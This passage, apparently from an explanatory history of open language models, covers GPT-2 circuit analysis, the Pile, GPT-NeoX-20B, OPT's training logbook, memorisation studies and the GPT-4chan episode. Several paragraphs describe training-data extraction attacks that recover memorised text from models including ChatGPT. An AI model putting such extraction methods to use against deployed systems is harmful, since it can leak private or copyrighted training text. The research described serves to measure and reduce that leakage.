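To test the whole explanation, the researchers switched off attention heads. Setting a head's output to zero gave erratic results, perhaps because later parts of the model rely on the head's usual level of activity. So they replaced the output with its average over sentences that had the same template but three unrelated names. The average still shows that there is a name at this point, but not which name or whether it is a repeat.

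When the team switched off every head outside the circuit, the remaining 26 heads still produced 87% of the original logit difference, enough to make "Mary" about 22 times as probable as "John". This result alone does not show that the explanation is complete. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads came even closer to the full model's performance, yet when the team switched off all three name mover heads in the full model, the logit difference fell by only 5% because the backup heads took over.

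They therefore added a stricter test, switching off the same heads in the circuit and in the full model. If the circuit contains everything the model uses for the task, both should get worse by the same amount. This held for randomly chosen heads and for whole groups. But when the team searched for the worst cases, they found sets of heads that, when switched off, left the two logit differences up to 3.09 apart, nearly as much as the full model's entire score. Most of these sets mixed heads from several groups, and the team could not say what they had in common.

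The explanation also leaves out the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the components in each layer that process each position separately. The model cannot do the task when all the MLPs after the first layer are switched off, so they contribute something the 26 heads do not explain.

The circuit gave the team a testable prediction. If GPT-2 small relies on detecting repeated names, repeating "Mary" should cause errors. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two halves of the example, and the model then rated the wrong name as more likely 23% of the time. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, this happened only 0.4% of the time. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found such examples without knowing about the circuit.

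### What the missing data and recipe cost

OpenAI removed Wikipedia from WebText, GPT-2's unpublished training dataset, and applied what it called heuristic cleaning, but OpenWebText2's *WebText Background* notes that it did not disclose the rules. Gokaslan and Cohen, the Brown students who replicated GPT-2, had to devise their own for their substitute, OpenWebText. They compared documents by their overlapping runs of five words or tokens and removed those with a similarity above 0.5, then dropped anything shorter than 128 tokens. The UCI Machine Learning Repository lists the result as 8,013,769 documents and 40 gigabytes, almost exactly the size OpenAI had reported for WebText, though nobody outside OpenAI can check how similar the contents are.

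OpenWebText, the Brown students' copy of OpenAI's unpublished data, became a standard dataset anyway. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* reports that it was the most downloaded of 20,000 datasets on Hugging Face from February into April 2023, peaking at about 1.2 million downloads in a month. Facebook had used it to develop RoBERTa, the model that OpenAI fine-tuned to detect GPT-2's text.

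OpenWebText is less useful as a substitute for WebText when studying memorisation. Researchers now commonly give a model 50 tokens from its training data and check whether it produces the next 50, as *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes. To do this with GPT-2, an outsider has to guess which passages it was trained on. If the model fails to continue a passage from OpenWebText, the reason may be that the passage was never in WebText.

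The recipe for training GPT-2 is still missing, although the computation has become much cheaper. Willison (2026) quotes an estimate that OpenAI's training run in 2019 cost about $43,000, and that about $73 now buys a model with a better average score on 22 tests. Matching GPT-2 in every respect is harder than training a model that scores better on a set of tests.

In *Why do OpenAI's GPT-2 weights beat mine?*, Thomas (2026) has tried to match GPT-2 small. His models have nearly the same design but more parameters (163 million) because, unlike GPT-2, they do not use the same table of weights for both input and output. He normally trains them on 3.2 billion tokens of FineWeb, a public collection of web text. Some have a lower loss than GPT-2 small on FineWeb text they were not trained on, but training on other text from the same collection gives them an advantage.

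Thomas also fine-tunes each model on examples of instructions and answers until its loss on separate examples starts to rise. GPT-5.5 then marks the model's answers to new instructions out of 100. GPT-2 small has scored higher than all of his models on this test. He found a bug in the test, and fixing it changed the order of his own models but left both of OpenAI's ahead.

He suspected that OpenAI had simply trained for longer, so he trained two models on twice his usual amount of text. The table gives scores from one round of marking:

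| Model | Loss on web text | Instruction score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-2 medium | 3.231 | 42.91 |
| OpenAI, GPT-2 small | 3.500 | 25.66 |
| Thomas, 3.2 billion tokens | 3.419 | 17.53 |
| Thomas, 6.4 billion tokens | 3.325 | 18.75 |
| Thomas, 3.2 billion tokens twice | 3.326 | 18.45 |
| Thomas, best earlier model on instructions | 3.420 | 20.25 |

The longer training clearly lowered the loss. The instruction scores rose by about one point, which Thomas considers within the noise of the marking.

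Thomas's experiment could not rule out his explanation, because he did not know how long OpenAI had trained GPT-2. He estimated 42 passes through WebText from another person's report. GPT-2's developers had told Carlini and colleagues that the number was about 12, which the extraction paper cites in a footnote as personal communication. WebText holds roughly 10 billion tokens, so 12 passes would be about 120 billion, and Thomas's longer runs covered about 5% of that.

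It is also uncertain whether OpenAI used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a model during training. Thomas notes that the GPT-2 paper does not mention it, although a textbook and the settings in Hugging Face's version of the model indicate that OpenAI did. OpenAI's published code does not settle the question because it leaves out the training code, as the user simeneide found in *Dropout?*. The question matters for the name-picking circuit too, since Wang and colleagues suspect that dropout gave GPT-2 small its backup heads by training it to work with parts missing. Testing that idea would require training similar models with and without dropout, since the original training details are not available.

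Thomas works alone, mostly at home, and his instruction test is noisy. But seven years after the release, he has more text and better hardware for a model of this size than most researchers had in 2019, and he still cannot tell whether the difference comes from the data, the length of training or some other choice. Leahy ran into the same lack of detail in 2019.

### Newer studies and larger models

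Researchers still use the name-picking task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* reports that GPT-2 small gets 79.7% of the sentences right, compared with 99.3% in the original study. The figures probably differ because Wang and colleagues compared only the two names, while the newer study scores the model on producing the expected next token. The lower score was useful because the experiment needed both successes and failures to compare.

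A well-known circuit is a poor test of whether an AI system can discover circuits by itself. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reprints an answer in which GPT-5 describes what the name mover and S-inhibition heads do. The answer credits the work to Anthropic, although Wang and colleagues were at Redwood Research and the University of California, Berkeley. GPT-5 had evidently learned about the circuit from its training text. An AI agent that correctly describes the circuit may therefore be repeating published results, even if it was supposed to find them by experiment.

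The finding from GPT-2 that language models memorise training text has held up well in much larger models. In the later conference version of the *Scalable Extraction* paper, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) report that an attacker can extract gigabytes of training data from models including Pythia, GPT-Neo, LLaMA and ChatGPT. The finding generalised partly because it concerns a model's output, so researchers can test it on another model without finding matching internal components.

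There is much less evidence that the circuit generalizes to other models. Wang and colleagues expected detailed studies of one small model to help explain others, as biologists' work on a few species does. Some of their findings are general enough for this, such as the warning that a model may have backups for the part a researcher switches off, but the 26 heads are specific to one set of weights. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, which is less than three times as large, the team again found that only a few heads directly affected the choice of name. Some of these did not attend to either name, however, so the explanation does not apply unchanged to the larger model.

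## EleutherAI's models and the Pile

In May 2020, OpenAI described GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as the largest GPT-2. OpenAI kept the weights private and in June began offering the model as a commercial service. That summer, a group of volunteers set out to build a comparable model that anyone could download. The group, which took the name EleutherAI, never built a model as large as GPT-3. But it published a large training dataset, the Pile, and several models trained on it, the largest with 20 billion parameters.

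### GPT-3 without the weights

OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for offering an API instead of publishing the weights. The income would help pay for its research. The models were too large for most organisations to run, so an API would make them available to smaller businesses. And OpenAI could respond to misuse, which it could not do once people had the weights. OpenAI found it hard to predict how people would use the models, so it thought it safer to start with few users and admit more over time.

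Customers had to submit each application for review before it went live. OpenAI asked who would use the application and how freely they could generate text. It promised to cut off anyone who used the service for harassment, spam or astroturfing. In a later comment to the US government, OpenAI said it had to consider again how to release a model because GPT-3 was much more capable than any earlier language model.

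Few researchers could use GPT-3 at first. By September 2020 OpenAI had admitted very few of the tens of thousands of applicants to its academic programme. That month Microsoft obtained an exclusive licence to the model itself. OpenAI kept a waiting list for the API until November 2021.

Even researchers with access lacked basic facts about the models. In *The Pile*, Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) tested how well the four GPT-3 models on the API predicted the text in EleutherAI's dataset, and plotted the results against model size. OpenAI had not disclosed the sizes, so Gao and colleagues assumed 2.7, 6.7, 13 and 175 billion parameters. EleutherAI later worked out that the three smaller models had only 350 million, 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion, and OpenAI confirmed it. The measured improvement therefore came from a 500-fold increase in size, not a 65-fold one, so GPT-3 improved with size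 more slowly than the plot suggested.

### Building the Pile

EleutherAI dates its founding to July 2020, when Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao opened a server on Discord, a chat platform, for people who wanted to replicate GPT-3. Leahy still had access to Google's AI chips from his attempt to replicate GPT-2. OpenAI had not released GPT-3's training data, so the volunteers collected their own and presented it on New Year's Day 2021.

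The Pile contains 825 gibibytes (about 886 gigabytes) of mostly English text, in 211 million documents from 22 sources. The volunteers repeated the sources they thought were of higher quality, so one training pass through the Pile covers 1,254 gibibytes. It includes Wikipedia three times but the general web pages only once.

| Source | Size (GiB) | Times seen per pass | Share of training text |
|---|---|---|---|
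| Web pages from Common Crawl, a public archive | 227 | 1 | 18.1% |
| Biomedical papers | 90 | 2 | 14.4% |
| Books3, a collection of 196,640 books | 101 | 1.5 | 12.1% |
| Web pages linked from Reddit | 63 | 2 | 10.0% |
| Preprints, mostly in mathematics, physics and computing | 56 | 2 | 9.0% |
| Source code from GitHub | 95 | 1 | 7.6% |
| US court opinions | 51 | 1.5 | 6.1% |
| Questions and answers from Stack Exchange | 32 | 2 | 5.1% |
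| 14 smaller sources | 109 | 1.5 to 3 | 17.6% |

To find out whether the variety helped, Gao and colleagues trained three 1.3-billion-parameter models of the same design on about 40 gigabytes of text each. One used the Pile, one filtered web pages and one unfiltered web pages. On a test made from Wikipedia articles, the Pile model had a perplexity of 5.59 (lower is better), compared with 8.27 for the filtered-web model and 11.75 for the unfiltered one. On LAMBADA, which tests predicting a word from a long passage, the Pile and filtered-web models were almost equally accurate, at 50.1% and 49.7%. The Pile model did much better on source code and scientific papers, as one would expect, since it had trained on far more of them.

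Most of the volunteers' unusual decisions concerned documentation. *Datasheet for the Pile* (Biderman, Bicheno and Gao, 2022) describes where each source came from, how the team collected it and what is known about its age and errors. It also acknowledges gaps, such as how the subtitle collection was assembled. The volunteers worked in their own time, and people who collected new data were invited to be co-authors.

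Gao and colleagues also measured objectionable content in the Pile. In sentences that mentioned Muslims, "radical" was unusually common, and the words most strongly associated with phrases such as "black man" included "unarmed", "criminal" and "scary". The team chose to document such material and leave most of it in, because what is suitable depends on the model someone wants to train. When a journalist raised the problem of bias for VentureBeat's *Meet the people trying to replicate and open source OpenAI's GPT-3*, the team said it had performed "extensive bias analysis". The analysis helps researchers trace a model's bias to its data, but it does not make the model less biased.

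### From GPT-Neo to GPT-NeoX-20B

The first large models trained on the Pile were two versions of GPT-Neo, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters. EleutherAI regarded them as practice and left them on its hard drives for months before publishing them on 21 March 2021. The attention they received surprised the group. In June it published the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, which performed about as well as the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 model.

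The volunteers needed more hardware to train a larger model. CoreWeave, a cloud company, agreed to lend them graphics processors for free if they thanked it prominently and published the weights. A worldwide chip shortage then delayed the work for most of 2021. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) describes the resulting model, which has 20 billion parameters and which they trained on 96 processors.

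The training took 150,000 steps of about 3.15 million tokens each, or 472 billion tokens (EleutherAI's history gives 400 billion). At six operations per parameter per token, that is about 5.6 × 10²² operations. Each processor sustained 117 trillion operations a second, so the run would have taken about 58 days without interruptions. Some interruptions happened because the volunteers had forgotten to move checkpoints off a disk before it filled up. GPT-3, trained on about 300 billion tokens, needed between five and six times as much computation.

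EleutherAI published the weights of GPT-NeoX-20B on 9 February 2022 under a permissive licence. The model was then the largest of its type that anyone could freely download, but by the end of the year it was tied for sixth. Since other organisations were now publishing large models, EleutherAI no longer trained models just to make them available, and turned to studying them.

Most developers at the time trained a model on each document only once, and many removed duplicates because several papers had reported that this improved the model. Black and colleagues left the Pile's repeated documents in and continued training into a second pass, and the loss on held-out text kept falling. They could not tell why their results differed from those papers, because none of the papers had released models that showed the improvement. They still recommended deduplication for models used in products, since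 it reduces how much training text a model leaks.

EleutherAI's models are only loosely a suite. GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B differ in training software, tokeniser and amount of training text as well as in size, so Black and colleagues joined them with a dashed line in their charts. Their designs also differ slightly because of a programming mistake in GPT-NeoX-20B that the team noticed too late to correct, though small experiments suggested that it made no difference.

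The team saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps so that others could study how the model developed during training. EleutherAI had received no serious requests for these checkpoints by the time it wrote up its second year. At two bytes per parameter, 150 checkpoints would take up about 6 terabytes, and they cover only one model size. Researchers took up such studies after EleutherAI published Pythia, which has checkpoints for models of many sizes.

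Black and colleagues tested their own models with and without worked examples in the prompt, but could afford to run GPT-3 only without them, which limited the comparison. They also found that scores on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, depended heavily on the scoring method. The recommended method compares the probabilities a model gives to the answer letters. Comparing the probabilities of the full answers instead raised performance by about as much as going from 6.7 billion to 175 billion parameters.

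### The case for publishing

EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model* argues for publishing a model like GPT-3, mainly to help safety research. Researchers need a model's weights to study what happens inside it, and some abilities, such as learning a task from a few examples in the prompt, become noticeable only in large models. GPT-3 had already been in use without a catastrophe, so EleutherAI was confident that models of that size were not dangerous on a global scale. It wanted researchers to learn as much as possible from them before more dangerous ones arrived.

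EleutherAI also argued that withholding the weights would not stop the most dangerous users from obtaining a model. In its view, more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 was done when OpenAI published the paper, because it showed that a simple method worked if one spent enough money. Several companies and institutes had since built very large models of their own. EleutherAI expected the most dangerous 1% of users to cause over 99% of the harm and to be the best able to obtain a model anyway.

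EleutherAI argued that delaying release would not fix the underlying problem with disinformation, that people are easy to deceive online. It said troll farms and recommendation algorithms were already doing more harm than language models. It compared the models to Photoshop, which society had learned to live with, and accused companies of "security theatre" when they put a model behind a paid API and called it a contribution to safety.

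Leahy, who had withheld his copy of GPT-2 in 2019 to set a precedent for later models, was now a co-founder of EleutherAI, which was committed to publishing. The two positions are partly compatible because EleutherAI accepted that some models could be too dangerous to release. It would not have released a model with a quadrillion parameters, because nobody could know what it might do. But people had repeatedly raised safety concerns about its own project, and the group went ahead.

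EleutherAI's limit of a quadrillion parameters is also too high to be much of a guide. It is over 5,000 times the size of GPT-3, and the group did not say what evidence would make it withhold a model between those sizes. Its claim that the top 1% of users cause 99% of the harm is a guess, and it gives little weight to harm from spammers and harassers who would use a free model but could not pay to train one.

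EleutherAI wrote that if volunteers with donated computers could build such a model, "just about anyone can", but its own experience suggests otherwise. It had free use of Google's chips and then of a cluster built for the project, but still needed 19 months to produce a model about a ninth the size of GPT-3. The argument holds better for rich organisations, since Meta trained a model of GPT-3's size within two years of the GPT-3 paper.

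Some people who shared EleutherAI's concern about advanced AI objected that its work would hasten the technology's arrival. The Long-Term Future Fund, which finances research on these risks, declined to support the group because its work looked mostly like research on making models more capable. Gao and colleagues accepted that the Pile could speed up AI development, but replied that stopping the technology was nearly impossible and that people could learn to make AI safe only by building and testing it. Neither reply shows that this particular dataset was worth the faster development. The group's better defence was that its models were far behind the leading ones, so they greatly expanded what outside researchers could study while adding little to what the most advanced developers could do.

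In March 2022 Leahy launched Conjecture, an AI safety research company. EleutherAI's history, written mostly in jokes, mentions his wish to keep hazardous findings private as one reason, but gives more weight to the difficulty of getting volunteers to do boring work.

### How memorisation grows

Only OpenAI could confirm that the passages found by the extraction attack on GPT-2 were in the model's training data. With EleutherAI's models, researchers could start from the training data. For *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), Carlini, Lee and colleagues took passages from the Pile, gave a model the beginning of each and checked whether it produced the next 50 tokens exactly. They always selected the model's most probable next token, so the output involved no random sampling.

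They found that memorisation grew with the size of the model, with the number of times a passage occurred in the training data and with the length of the prompt. All three relationships were log-linear, which means that each multiplication of the quantity adds about the same number of percentage points:

share memorised ≈ a + b · log₁₀(x)

Here x is the model size, the number of copies or the prompt length, and a and b are constants fitted separately for each of the three. For model size, b was about 19 percentage points. GPT-J is 48 times larger than the smallest GPT-Neo model, which has 125 million parameters, so the formula predicts that GPT-J would memorise about 32 percentage points more of the test passages.

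GPT-J completed 33% of the test passages when the prompt was 50 tokens long and 65% when it was 450 tokens long.

A large model might also complete a passage by guessing predictable text. To measure this, the team gave the same test to the largest GPT-2, which had not trained on the Pile. It completed about 6% of the passages, compared with 40% for the GPT-Neo model of similar size. Most of GPT-Neo's completions must therefore come from having seen the text.

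These percentages apply only to the team's sample, which deliberately included many heavily repeated passages because a random sample would have contained too few to measure the effect of repetition. The share is far lower for ordinary text, though the team estimated that GPT-J had memorised at least 1% of its training data. The relationships became more complicated when Carlini and colleagues compared different model families, so the constants from EleutherAI's models do not predict how much another developer's model has memorised.

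The results help explain why Black and colleagues saw no harm in repeated documents. Loss on new text measures how well a model predicts passages it has not seen, and it can keep falling while the model memorises more of the passages it was trained on.

### Truthfulness and model size

The other well-known result from this family is that a larger model can be less truthful. In *TruthfulQA* (2021), Lin, Hilton and Evans wrote 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. One asks what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. They tested models including GPT-3, GPT-2 and EleutherAI's. People answered 94% of the questions truthfully, and the best model answered 58% truthfully. GPT-J was 17% less truthful than the smaller GPT-Neo model with 125 million parameters.

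The researchers attributed this result to language models learning to imitate their training text, which larger models do better. If many web pages contain the claim that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, a model that predicts web pages well will repeat it. The larger models did better on ordinary trivia questions of a similar form, as expected if they had learned more facts but also reproduced popular errors more closely.

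Two features of the test exaggerate the effect. An answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so a small model could score well by giving vague or irrelevant answers. The researchers also wrote more than half of the questions by trying them on the largest GPT-3 and discarding those it usually got right. They did not use GPT-J to select questions, so this selection cannot explain its result, although models trained on similar text may share many of the same errors.

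Later models were more truthful, mainly because developers trained them to do more than imitate text. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's base model was only slightly better on TruthfulQA than GPT-3.5, the earlier model behind ChatGPT, but that it was much better after further training on people's ratings of its answers. The early finding that larger models are less truthful therefore holds for base models of 2021 on questions chosen for their popular wrong answers, and is not a general law.

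### GPT-4chan

In June 2022, Yannic Kilcher, a YouTuber and AI researcher, fine-tuned GPT-J on millions of posts from /pol/, a board on the anonymous forum 4chan known for hateful and extremist content. Other researchers had already collected and published the posts. The new model, GPT-4chan, wrote convincing posts in the style of the board, including racist and sexist insults.

Kilcher then used the model to run a bot that posted thousands of messages on /pol/, without telling the other users. Most people who replied did not know they were arguing with a machine, although some became suspicious. Kilcher also published the weights on Hugging Face, where anyone could download them.

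Hugging Face first restricted access to the model and then disabled it. Clément Delangue, the company's chief executive, joined the discussion on the model's page, which was unusual for a decision about a single upload. Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford University organised a statement condemning the deployment, and more than 300 researchers and other experts signed it. The signatories accepted that there might be good reasons to train a model on toxic text, such as detecting it, but they objected to Kilcher deploying his model among people who had not agreed to take part in an experiment.

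Kilcher replied that he had wanted to see how the model would behave in a real setting and to start a debate. He also thought his critics had not shown any actual harm, since /pol/ was already full of such posts. He pointed out that GPT-4chan scored higher than GPT-J and GPT-3 on TruthfulQA. The higher score is hard to take as evidence that a model trained on conspiracy theories is honest, and it is a reason to be careful about what the test measures.

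Kilcher's defence is partly convincing for the board itself, because a few thousand more hateful posts probably made little difference to people who read hundreds of them a day. But the same method would work with posts written for a different forum, where readers do not expect abuse and a flood of it could drive them away. The episode shows that one person with a published dataset and an open model could produce posts at scale that passed as human-written, at least on a board where short, crude messages are normal. It does not show how often people with worse intentions have done the same, since they would not announce it as Kilcher did.

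OpenAI could have closed Kilcher's account if he had tried this through its API. Hugging Face disabled GPT-4chan, but GPT-J and the 4chan posts remained available to anyone who wanted to repeat the fine-tuning.

### Books3 and the future of the data

Books3 made up about an eighth of the Pile's training text. Shawn Presser, an independent developer, had made it from a copy of Bibliotik, a private site where people shared books without publishers' permission. Gao and colleagues disclosed this, and recorded for each source whether it was public, whether using it complied with the host's terms and whether the writers had consented. For Books3, they noted that complying with the terms meant little, because the rights holders had not authorised the host to post the books.

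EleutherAI thought that the doctrine of fair use in American copyright law allowed it to include copyrighted books in the Pile. Its reasons were that the project was non-commercial, that it turned the books into a form useless for reading but useful for training, and that it needed whole books because models learn from connections across long stretches of text. EleutherAI warned that the law differed between countries, and it published the code for building the Pile so that users could leave out any source. It could not offer a version without copyrighted works because it did not know which individual texts were under copyright.

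The non-commercial part of this argument applies better to EleutherAI than to the companies that used its dataset, such as AI21 Labs, which trained its commercial model Jurassic-1 on the Pile. Gao and colleagues also recognised that copying and distributing a dataset may infringe copyright even if training on it does not, a distinction many AI researchers overlooked at the time.

In the summer of 2023, the Rights Alliance, a Danish group that represents publishers and other rights holders, sent takedown notices to sites that hosted Books3, the Pile's collection of books, and copies of the Pile disappeared from the web. Hugging Face marked its version of Books3 as defunct because of reported copyright infringement. Authors also sued several AI companies. In June 2025, an American judge in one of these cases ruled that training Anthropic's models on books was fair use but that keeping a permanent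 library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic had downloaded Books3 among other collections.

The loss of the data limits research even though the models remain available. Anyone can download GPT-J, but repeating the memorisation experiment also requires the text it was trained on. Other people have posted versions of the Pile without Books3 and other disputed sources. These are enough for many studies, but a researcher who finds that GPT-J can recite a page of a novel cannot use them to count how often that page occurred in its training data. The same problem affects research on Pythia, which was also trained on the Pile. A researcher who kept a full copy can still do this work, but cannot assume that sharing the copy is lawful.

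EleutherAI and its partners responded with a new dataset, the Common Pile, in June 2025. It contains 8 terabytes of text from 30 sources, about nine times as much as the original Pile, and includes only works in the public domain or under licences that let anyone use and share them. To test the dataset, the team trained two models with 7 billion parameters, called Comma, one on one trillion tokens and the other on two trillion. They performed about as well as Meta's first two Llama models of the same size, which were trained with a similar amount of computation. EleutherAI now lists openly licensed datasets among its main lines of work.

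Owners who have openly licensed their work have no general reason to demand the Common Pile's removal, so other researchers are more likely to find it still available in ten years. Some legal risk remains, because people sometimes attach an open licence to a work they do not own. The Common Pile also cannot replace the original Pile for research on older models. GPT-Neo, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B were trained on Books3, and researchers can determine what the models learned from it only if they have Books3.

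## OPT, a large model available to researchers on request

EleutherAI's largest model was about a ninth the size of GPT-3. On 3 May 2022 Meta, which owns Facebook, announced a family of models ranging up to GPT-3's size. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes nine models with 125 million, 350 million, 1.3 billion, 2.7 billion, 6.7 billion, 13 billion, 30 billion, 66 billion and 175 billion parameters. The team wanted to match GPT-3 in size and performance, and copied most of its design and training settings, partly to lower the risk of an unstable training run.

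The OPT models' average score on 14 language tasks rose with size much as GPT-3's had, at least without worked examples in the prompt. Zhang and colleagues left out two other tasks that seemed to favour one family or the other. On one of these, they could not reproduce GPT-3's published score through OpenAI's API and suspected that the two teams had tested differently. The largest OPT model recognised hate speech better than GPT-3 did. It also wrote more toxic text and showed more bias on a test of stereotypes, scoring 69.5 to GPT-3's 67.2. The team suspected that Reddit discussions in the training data contributed to all three results.

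### Who could get the weights

Anyone could download the models with up to 66 billion parameters, but access to the largest, OPT-175B, required an application. Meta accepted applications from academic researchers, from people in government and civil society organisations, and from industrial research laboratories. The same non-commercial licence covered all the models.

Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022) argues that only a few rich laboratories could study models of this size properly, and that this held back work on bias and toxicity. Zhang and colleagues wanted a wider group to help define what counts as risk and harm. They considered the technology premature for commercial use and restricted the largest model to research so that people would measure its faults before anyone built products on it.

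They also hoped to save energy, since other groups could use OPT-175B instead of training their own model. They estimated that training it had emitted 75 tons of carbon dioxide, or about twice that including trial runs, the smaller models and downtime, compared with 500 tons for GPT-3. Sharing the weights saves energy only if it stops somebody from training a similar model, and the BigScience project was already training BLOOM, which is about the same size.

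By late July more than 4,500 individuals and institutions had asked for OPT-175B, according to Meta AI's *Applications of Meta’s OPT-175B* (2022). Meta had admitted 668 organisations in 49 countries, including about 300 universities and 80 industrial laboratories. Their plans included designing proteins, translating languages with little written text and moderating online platforms. Staff checked each application by hand and gave priority to people who had published before, had a university or research laboratory email address, and described their project in detail. These rules are a sensible way to find real researchers quickly, but they favour established researchers, which fits poorly with the aim of bringing in new voices.

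Successful applicants received a link to download the weights. After that, Meta could rely only on the licence to control what applicants did with the weights. Meta released LLaMA under a similar arrangement nine months later, and its weights leaked.

It is unclear what harm the application process prevented, because people who were turned away could still download OPT-66B, fine-tune it and run it unobserved. The process would have reduced misuse only if OPT-175B was considerably more useful to a spammer or propagandist than a model about a third its size. Zhang and colleagues compared OPT-175B's toxicity with that of other developers' models, which does not show whether it was more useful for misuse than OPT-66B.

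Approved applicants also needed the hardware to run the model. Meta's code ran OPT-175B on 16 V100 graphics processors, each with 32 gigabytes of memory according to IEEE Spectrum, or 512 gigabytes in total.

### The logbook

Meta also published the 114-page logbook its engineers kept while training OPT-175B. A reader on the fast.ai forum, in *Facebook Research's Metaseq Lab Notebook*, describes it as a record of months of round-the-clock work by nine people.

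The run used 992 A100 graphics processors and lasted about two months. Hardware failures forced the engineers to restart it by hand at least 35 times. Each time, they paused the run, tested the servers, removed the faulty ones and resumed from the last checkpoint. They replaced more than 100 servers in total, and from this they estimated that the run had also restarted automatically at least 70 times. Servers of this type usually hold eight processors, so the run would have used 124 at a time. The number replaced was therefore close to the number in use, though some servers may have failed more than once.

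The loss also diverged several times, meaning that it rose when it should have been falling. Zhang and colleagues noticed that when this happened, the activations in the model's last layer, which are the numbers it computes as it processes text, tended to become very large, and a number called the loss scale tended to fall to zero.

The team needed a loss scale because it stored the weights as 16-bit numbers. This format cannot represent very small values, so many of the calculated adjustments to the weights would round to zero. To avoid this, the training program multiplies the loss by the loss scale before calculating the adjustments, then divides the adjustments by the same amount. If the enlarged numbers are too big for the format, the program skips that update and lowers the loss scale. A loss scale that keeps falling is therefore a sign that the numbers inside the model are growing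 out of control.

When this happened, the engineers stopped the run, lowered the learning rate (which sets how far the weights move at each step), and restarted from an earlier checkpoint. They chose one where the loss scale was still at least 1 and after which the activations shrank again. This let the run recover and continue.

The engineers originally planned to raise the learning rate over the first 2,000 steps and then lower it smoothly to a tenth of its peak. They changed this schedule several times, and early in the run they also lowered the limit on the size of a single adjustment from 1.0 to 0.3. They tried a simpler training algorithm, but the model soon stopped improving and they went back to the old one. Resetting the loss scale fixed some divergences but not others. A newer version of the training software made the activations smaller and the run faster.

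The web page *OPT-175B* estimates how much time the training run lost. The run lasted 63 days, from 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022, although one of the engineers gave the training time as 56 days. At the reported speed, the calculations needed about 33 days, so the processors did useful work for 52% to 59% of the time. But the reported speed was the highest the team achieved, so some of the lost time may have come from slow running rather than stoppages.

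Developers had usually published only the final recipe for a model. Zhang and colleagues thought one reason was that testing each improvised change separately was too expensive, since it would mean repeating much of the run without that change. ML Engineering's *Resources* (2024) lists an earlier public record of this kind than OPT's logbook, BigScience's notes from its 2021 experiments with a model of 108 billion parameters. But OPT's logbook covered a completed model of GPT-3's size. The developers of GLM-130B, another large model, published a logbook the same year as OPT's.

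Another team could learn from the logbook how much time and staff to allow, which warning signs to watch for and how to choose a restart point. But Meta's engineers had applied the remedies one after another in a single run, so the team could not tell which ones were necessary.

The failure counts still serve as a benchmark. Slides for a talk (sam.onl, 2026) compare them with those for Llama 3 405B, a later Meta model that used about 16,000 processors for 54 days. That run failed 419 times, about once every three hours, and recovered automatically in 99% of cases. Each processor averaged roughly one failure every 2,100 days, compared with one restart every 600 days for OPT. The two teams may have counted differently, but hardware that failed as often as OPT's would have interrupted the larger run about once an hour.

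### How models of different sizes learn

In *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022) used OPT to find out whether large models learn the same things as small ones, in the same order. They obtained checkpoints from OPT's developers for models of six sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, all trained on the same data with the same tokeniser.

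They first followed individual tokens. For each token in its context, they measured the model's perplexity at successive checkpoints and fitted a straight line:

perplexity at checkpoint i / perplexity at starting checkpoint j ≈ α + β · (i − j)

A clearly negative β meant the model was still learning to predict the token, and a clearly positive β meant it was getting worse at predicting it. The team counted a token as already learned if its perplexity showed no clear trend and stayed within 5% of its average at the start and end. About 60% of tokens fit one of these three descriptions.

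The larger models had also stopped improving on the tokens that the 1.3-billion-parameter model had learned after a tenth of its training. These were mostly prepositions, words such as "the", and punctuation. Smaller models were still improving on the tokens that OPT-175B had learned by the same stage. Some tokens became harder for the 1.3-billion-parameter model to predict as training went on. In larger models, the perplexity of these tokens rose and then fell. Xia and colleagues could not explain this or find what the tokens had in common.

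They then looked for text that small models predict better than large ones. Replacing words with random tokens did not produce any. Even when all the tokens were random, the larger models had lower perplexity, probably because they were better at picking up patterns from the preceding text. Wrong answers to multiple-choice questions did not work either.

So the team generated the text by combining two models. At each position, they subtracted the 30-billion-parameter model's probability for every token from the 125-million model's:

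score = p(small model) − p(large model)

They discarded negative scores, rescaled the rest to add up to 1, and chose the next token from this distribution, which favours words that the small model gives a higher probability than the large one does. The resulting sentences were grammatical but made little sense. One began "Fortunately, the day wasn't all that great" and then described a person waking her husband and finding that she was still asleep.

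The larger the model, the worse it predicted this text. The same was true of EleutherAI's GPT-Neo models, which were not used to produce it. Checkpoints showed that models of every size became better at predicting such sentences early in training. The smallest stayed at that stage, while the larger ones later gave them lower probabilities. This suggests that a small model can learn grammar quite well, and that much of what a larger one adds is knowledge of what is likely to be true.

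The last experiment used 74 sets of multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, with two worked examples in each prompt. Accuracy depended closely on a model's perplexity on ordinary text, and small and large models with the same perplexity scored about the same. On some tasks, accuracy rose gradually across training checkpoints, even though ability appeared to jump suddenly between one finished model and the next. Much of the gain on these tasks came after perplexity fell below 8.

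With the same amount of computation, smaller models usually scored higher than larger ones. The learning rate, which Hoffmann and colleagues had found to be a problem in earlier comparisons, may partly explain this. After equal computation, a small model is much further through its training, when the learning rate is lower. Xia and colleagues also warn that perplexity may be a poorer guide when models differ in training data or design.

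### Fitting OPT-175B on cheaper hardware

Storing each of OPT-175B's weights in one byte instead of two cuts its size in half, to 175 gigabytes, but earlier methods made large models much less accurate. Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) explained why in *LLM.int8()* and devised a method that avoids this loss of accuracy.

One byte, or 8 bits, is enough for whole numbers from −127 to 127. The simplest method divides a block of numbers by the largest one, ignoring signs, and stretches the result over that range:

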